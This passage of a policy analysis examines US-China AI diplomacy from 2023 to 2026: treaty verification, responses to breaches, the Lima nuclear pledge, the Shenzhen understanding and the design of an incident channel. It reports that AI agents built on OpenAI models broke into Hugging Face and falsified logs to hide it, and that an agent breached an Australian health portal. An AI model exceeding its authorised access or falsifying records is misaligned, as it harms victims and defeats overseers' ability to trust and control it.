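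The country under suspicion could refuse the second check. Baker and colleagues suggest treating a refusal as a breach in itself, and presuming that the country has something to hide, as nuclear inspectors do. This would stop a government from delaying indefinitely, but it would penalise one that had an honest reason to keep foreigners out of a military site. The agreement would need to offer an alternative for these sites, such as letting inspectors measure the power and data lines from outside the fence.

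War on the Rocks recommends that the parties decide in advance what counts as a serious breach and what will follow. They would set up a joint office to receive the records and request inspections. But if American and Chinese officials shared control of it equally, either side could block a finding against itself. The office could instead publish the measurements and leave each government to respond within agreed limits. For a small breach, the injured side might suspend chip sales or other benefits. For a large one, it might resume its own training. That threat is credible only if the injured side has kept its chips and staff ready, so a country would be less able to respond to cheating the more of its AI programme it had dismantled.

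Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared include some form of remote off switch, which appears to be a quicker remedy. Baker and colleagues would require several parties to approve any such use of monitoring equipment. That guards against abuse, but the switch would be useless against a cheating government whose approval was required. If either government could act alone, it could shut down the other's AI at the start of a war, a risk that neither Beijing nor Washington is likely to accept.

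Any response also has to come quickly. If monitors noticed a 90-day training run after 30 days, inspectors took two more weeks to confirm it, and the governments took a month to decide what to do, only 16 days would remain before the model was finished. After that, the developer could copy the weights onto a few disks, and no inspector could prove that the developer had deleted every copy.

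## What Washington and Beijing have agreed on AI

Since 2023, the United States and China have endorsed a broad declaration, promised to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons, opened a dialogue and agreed to set up an incident channel. The only detailed account of the most ambitious step, the Shenzhen understanding on military decisions, comes from one American official's remarks on television. Neither country has accepted a limit on what it may build, so nothing they have agreed to yet would need chip registries or neutral data centres.

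### Bletchley, Geneva and Lima

The Bletchley Declaration of 1 November 2023 was the first text on AI safety that both governments endorsed. Twenty-eight countries and the European Union adopted it at a summit in England, warning that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether deliberate or unintentional. They resolved to study the risks together and to write their own safety policies, but set no standards that developers had to meet. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, China took part in the ministers' meeting but did not sign their statement, which dealt with thresholds for severe risks. At the Paris summit in February 2025, China signed the declaration but the United States refused to.

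President Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2023 to start government talks on AI. Officials met only once during Biden's presidency, in Geneva on 14 May 2024, and issued no joint statement. The Americans said they had raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese said they had objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The two sides had not agreed on a task for the talks, so neither broke a promise by letting them lapse. In 2024, each country also backed the other's non-binding UN General Assembly resolution on AI.

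The clearest commitment dates from 16 November 2024, when Biden and Xi met in Lima and, in the White House's words, "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The Chinese account included the same point, which makes the promise harder for either government to disown. However, the promise covers only the decision itself. A leader with a few minutes to respond to an AI system's warning of an attack would still be making the decision, but perhaps on information that no human had checked. The Lima statement did not include the broader promise that the United States, Britain and France made in 2022, to keep humans involved in the steps that inform a nuclear decision as well as those that carry it out.

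### One dialogue with two names

Trump's summits with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and Washington in September led to an agreement to improve communication on AI risks, with the details coming in September, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. The May summit came at the start of what Xi calls a "constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, later described the AI dialogue as integral to that relationship, in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The phrase allows Chinese officials to keep talking, but it commits neither government to anything on AI.

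The first AI dialogue under Trump took place in New York in September. It was part of the eighth round of trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice-Premier He Lifeng led it, the state broadcaster CCTV (2026) reported. They discussed the risks and public benefits of AI and agreed on a channel for major incidents, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場* in Taiwan's United Daily News. Trump and Xi then approved the channel at the White House, although Trump said at the time that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

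Putting AI under the trade talks has advantages, because the two teams know each other, meet often and report to officials whom both presidents trust. But neither the Treasury nor a vice-premier for the economy commands armed forces or tests AI models. The arrangement also ties AI to tariffs, soybeans and rare earths, so a trade dispute that stopped the talks could stop the AI dialogue too.

The two governments use different names for their AI dialogue. The American announcement of 25 September called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement the next day called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing said it valued Washington's use of the new name but did not adopt it. Two months later, Xinhua's *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (2026) still used different terms for each side, reporting that Trump proposed cooperation on "super intelligence" and Xi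 warned about the risks of "artificial intelligence".

The difference in terms could matter in a written agreement, because most researchers use "superintelligence" only for AI far more capable than people. If a rule on military use said "superintelligence" in the American text and used the Chinese term in the other, a lawyer could argue that the American text did not cover the ordinary software that picks targets today. A definition at the start of the agreement would solve the problem, but the two governments have not published one.

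On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to use the next round to exchange practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in command, The Straits Times reported. United Daily News reported that the two sides had confirmed the round for 27 November. Neither government appears to have announced a result by early December, so the meeting may have been delayed or taken place quietly. According to United Daily News, the two sides committed in September to meet again before the end of the year, so a December meeting would still honour that commitment. Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, Sky News Arabia (2026) reported.

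### What Bessent and Xinhua reported from Shenzhen

Bessent gave more than one version of the Shenzhen understanding on CNBC on 20 November, the day after the two presidents met. In the Reuters report that The Straits Times carried, he first says that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", and later that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved".

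These are very different rules. Both navies have defensive guns that can fire at incoming missiles without waiting for an order. Such a gun, if controlled by AI, would break the first rule every time it fired but comply with the second as long as a person had ordered the ship into action. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, a Czech report, asks whether a commander could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm each attack. Bessent's second version suggests one approval for the whole operation is enough.

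On that reading, neither country would have to change much. The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it does not require a person to approve each shot. In a 2022 paper for the United Nations, China called autonomous weapons unacceptable only if they had several features at once, including being impossible to stop after launch. Keeping the promise would therefore be little evidence that either country would keep one that required bigger changes.

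The Chinese account is less detailed. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi says that the two countries should guard against the risks of AI and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua does not mention military decisions. It also presents the statement as Xi's own view, whereas it says that "the two sides agreed" to draw up an action plan for the wider relationship. Xi's wording covers civilian as well as military AI, but it is looser than Bessent's. A drone that chose its own targets might count as under human control if an officer could switch it off.

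Trump and Xi most likely expressed a general view that both hold, and Bessent described it more precisely than they had. He had named human judgement as a subject for the talks nine days before the summit, and Xi's sentence is consistent with his account, so he did not necessarily make up the agreement. But he was listing the achievements of Trump's trip and had reason to make them sound firm. The presidents met for about an hour and also had to cover trade, Taiwan and Iran, which left little time to settle the details of military command. In February both governments had declined to sign a declaration on military AI at an international summit in Spain, even though its principles were not binding.

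Their armed forces would have to turn that view into rules. Officers from the two countries met in Washington on 2 and 3 November to discuss crisis communication, and in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss safety at sea and in the air. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) describes both meetings without mentioning AI. It is therefore mainly economic officials who discuss AI, while the officers who would have to apply the understanding apparently discuss other subjects.

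### What would count as a breach

| Step | Form | Kind of agreement | What would break it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Published text with many signatories | Shared testing and safety standards, in outline only | Hardly anything, because it sets no standard |
| Geneva talks, May 2024 | One meeting, separate accounts | Channel for talk | Nothing, because neither side published a commitment |
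| Lima statement, November 2024 | The same promise in both governments' accounts | Declared rule of conduct | Letting a machine decide to use nuclear weapons |
| Beijing summit, May 2026 | Political understanding between leaders | Channel for talk | At most, a lasting refusal to discuss AI risks |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Separate announcements | Channel for warning and talk | Never setting up the channel, or knowingly hiding a serious incident |
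| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Spoken, with details from Bessent alone | Declared rule of conduct | On Bessent's account, starting a major operation without human involvement |

None of these steps limits training or deployment. If the governments exchange testing practices, as Bessent expects, they will move slightly closer to shared standards, but each could share its practices without letting the other test its models.

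Outsiders could recognise few of the breaches in the table. They could see whether the incident channel existed, and after a disaster they might learn that a government had kept quiet about it, but the two rules of conduct cover decisions made inside command posts. China has also not published the Shenzhen understanding. If a Chinese commander let an AI system start an attack, Washington could call that reckless, but Beijing could reply that it had never made the promise Bessent described. A short joint text would rule out that reply, even if it repeated his second version word for word.

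### What the incident channel still lacks

Bessent says either side should be able to send prompt warnings about serious incidents involving its models. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) notes that the public statements leave out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert. A good precedent for these details is the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident, which governments adopted five months after the 1986 Chernobyl disaster and which both the United States and China later joined. It applies to accidents whose radioactive release may cross a border and affect another country's safety. Each member names a contact point that is always available, and a country that gives notice can ask others to keep the information confidential.

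Experts disagree on a threshold for AI. Paul Triolo, who advises companies on Chinese technology policy at DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that one likely trigger would be an AI agent (a program that carries out tasks by itself) gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, an American think tank, expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

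In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and falsified logs to try to hide their activity. Triolo's threshold would have required Washington to tell Beijing about this attack by American agents on an American company, while Chan's probably would not have. Australia later said that an OpenAI agent had breached a government health-data portal. Neither threshold clearly covers that case, because the victim was in a third country and the reported harm was limited. A low threshold would produce earlier warnings but also more of them, and busy officials might come to treat them as routine.

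If criminals in a third country used a Chinese open-weight model to attack an American hospital, both the model's developer and the Chinese government might be unaware of it. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents and unexpected behaviour during research from deliberate attacks using AI. The distinction is useful because a developer can report its own accident, whereas the first warning of an attack will usually come from the victim. A government that had ordered the attack would have no reason to report it. The channel therefore needs a procedure for asking questions as well as one for sending warnings.

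The governments also have to name the offices responsible. Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff in existing AI safety institutions or in new regulatory bodies. On the American side, CAISI could assess a technical report, but it tests models and has no authority over the armed forces. Sisson says news of an incident affecting nuclear command systems, or similarly critical infrastructure, should reach both leaders quickly. A channel run only by the Treasury and its Chinese counterparts would add a step before the news reached them. As with the military hotlines, the staff would need standing orders to acknowledge a warning.

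Triolo thinks both countries must first require their big AI companies to report serious incidents domestically. No US federal law specifically requires this. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, normally within 15 days. China requires network operators to report serious cyber incidents within hours, but that rule would more readily cover the attack on Chan's hospital than a model that escaped its controls inside a laboratory and did no visible damage.

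A hypothetical example shows why these duties matter. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance in any month of a serious incident involving a Chinese model. If Beijing learns of 60 per cent of such incidents and tells Washington about 70 per cent of the ones it learns of, it reports 42 per cent of the total. After a month without a report, Washington should still put the chance of an unreported incident at about 6 per cent. If a reporting law let Beijing learn of 95 per cent of incidents, that chance would fall to 3.6 per cent, even if Beijing were no more honest. Beijing could make the same calculation about American incidents.

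Finally, to explain in a warning how an agent escaped, a government may have to reveal a software flaw that hackers could exploit until companies fixed it. Chinese rules make companies report newly found flaws to the industry ministry within 48 hours, and American researchers suspect that the Ministry of State Security sees those reports. American agencies keep some flaws secret for their own hacking. Triolo thinks the channel could stay useful when relations are tense, but only if it protects sensitive information well enough. The two governments could agree that a first warning needs to give only the time, the kind of system and the likely victims, with technical details to follow once the flaw is fixed. They could also promise not to use warnings for hacking or as evidence for sanctions, though the promise about hacking would be hard to verify.

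### How much further the two governments could go

Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the limited results of September may be close to the most the two countries can agree on. According to VOA, he argues that the United States is ahead in AI but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States therefore has a lead to protect and China hopes to erase it, so neither wants to freeze the competition where it stands.

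McGuire's argument rests on conflicting interests, so it is hard to answer with inspections or goodwill. Two governments that trusted each other completely could still disagree about who should be ahead when a limit took effect. The history of missile limits gives him some support, since the superpowers agreed on them only after the Soviet Union had roughly caught up. But the argument is much weaker against agreements that don't restrict the race, and he accepts that talks could help each government understand the risks and build some confidence. The Shenzhen understanding fits his view, because it went further than September but no written text of it exists.

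Triolo, Chan and Sisson expect little more than McGuire does, but they value it more. Sisson expected no breakthrough in November but thought even a modest agreement could be a foundation for later ones. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology would begin with a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. That conversation requires almost no trust, because safer Chinese laboratories would help China whether or not the United States reciprocated. The incident channel requires slightly more trust, because each side must believe some of what it hears, but victims and security companies can often check reports of attacks.

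The case for modest steps is weak where it claims that they lead to bigger ones. The Geneva meeting led to nothing further for two years, and the naval talks that began in 1998 did not lead to arms control. Small steps are worth taking if they are useful in themselves, as an incident channel would be. They could also produce the contact points and definitions that a larger agreement would need, but they would do little to remove the conflict of interests that McGuire describes.

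Others would rely on staying ahead. Bessent told CNBC that keeping American laboratories in the lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. Trump goes further and opposes "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" the technology, though he also says that "we have to watch it", as VOA reported. This approach needs neither trust nor verification, but it does require a lead large enough, and of the right kind, to protect the country that has it.

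For cyber defence this is partly true. A company with the best model can use it to find and repair flaws before a weaker model finds them, but hospitals and power grids have to install the repairs in time, and a lead of about half a year does not leave them long. A lead also does not protect Americans from accidents with American models, such as the agents that broke into Hugging Face. The Trump administration's request for an incident channel suggests that it accepts that staying ahead is not always enough. Its doctrine is better understood as an objection to limits on development than as an objection to every agreement with China.

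The best-known early case for going further is *The Path to AI Arms Control*, which Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison published in Foreign Affairs in October 2023. Kissinger had negotiated the first limits on Soviet and American missiles, and Allison is a Harvard political scientist who studies the risk of war between rising and established powers. They argued that the United States and China, as the two leading AI powers, shared an interest in preventing catastrophe and had little time to act. They drew on nuclear arms control but warned against imitating it, because private companies lead AI development, software is easy to copy and the technology changes much faster. They wanted Biden and Xi to begin talks at their summit the next month and saw a later role for an international agency like the IAEA.

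The two leaders did begin discussions, and the Geneva talks followed. The later part of the plan is harder because the proposed agency would need a right of inspection. Kissinger and Allison showed why both countries would gain from restraint, but each might still cheat if it would gain even more by doing so while the other complied. Their argument therefore depends on verification. It does not require much trust, since Kissinger's own negotiations took place between governments that trusted each other very little.

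In a September 2026 essay, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators in AI laboratories, then having companies coordinate the pace of progress, and finally cooperation between countries. He would slow American development by no more than the American lead over China, so the early steps do not depend on China's honesty, but they do require measuring that lead correctly, which is difficult when laboratories keep their best models private. Chinese officials might also ask why they should join a slowdown designed to keep America ahead, and cooperation between countries would require an answer to that question as well as a system of inspection.

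Some Americans want to act on AI without waiting for China. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, published an essay saying that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times smarter than they are, and calling for a change from the "default path" of development. Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress who shared the essay, wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence. If American laboratories endanger Americans, a national pause would reduce that danger whatever Beijing did. It would not address the risk from Chinese laboratories, which could reach the same abilities later, so over time Ansari's approach would also depend on China sharing her fear or accepting limits that others could verify.

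Chinese officials usually appeal to common interests. Foreign Minister Wang Yi told American visitors on 13 November that the two countries should expand cooperation on AI and resist turning it into a security issue, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Cui Tiankai, a former ambassador to Washington, asked why cooperation could not come first in AI, with competition kept within bounds. He said it would be a joke to treat a field devoted to intelligence with attitudes as foolish as fear and suspicion (吳's *中美AI博弈｜崔天凱指美切走大蛋糕*). Cui was talking mainly about shared economic gains. Those gains are real, but they do not show that either country would keep to a military limit if its rival could not check that it was complying.

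China also objects to Washington making AI agreements with a select group of countries. After the United States and nine other countries signed a declaration on AI in November, the foreign ministry's Mao Ning said that nobody should form closed circles or draw ideological lines in the field, Yicai (2026) reported. Guo wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI worldwide. A UN process would give smaller countries a say, and it would suit Beijing, which can expect more sympathy there than in a group of American allies. But the two governments could agree on a threshold for warning each other faster by themselves than through the UN, and Guo said that China was willing to keep talking to Washington directly.

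Two Chinese scholars were more practical after the Shenzhen summit. Wu Xinbo of Fudan University said officials should now improve communication and put the presidents' understandings into practice. He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, a think tank in Beijing, wanted Washington to deal with the friction caused by its new chip rule. Both spoke to the state-run Global Times for *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), so their remarks are unlikely to stray far from official policy. He Weiwen's request is the closest to a condition for further cooperation. Washington would find it hard to meet, because the chip controls protect the lead that Bessent and Amodei both want to keep.

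Neither these Chinese officials and scholars nor Bessent and Trump offered inspections or proposed a numerical limit. Researchers from China and Western countries went further than both governments in a joint paper on verification published in November. If either government offered to try out the paper's methods at one of its own data centres, it would give the other better evidence of its intentions than any of the statements so far.
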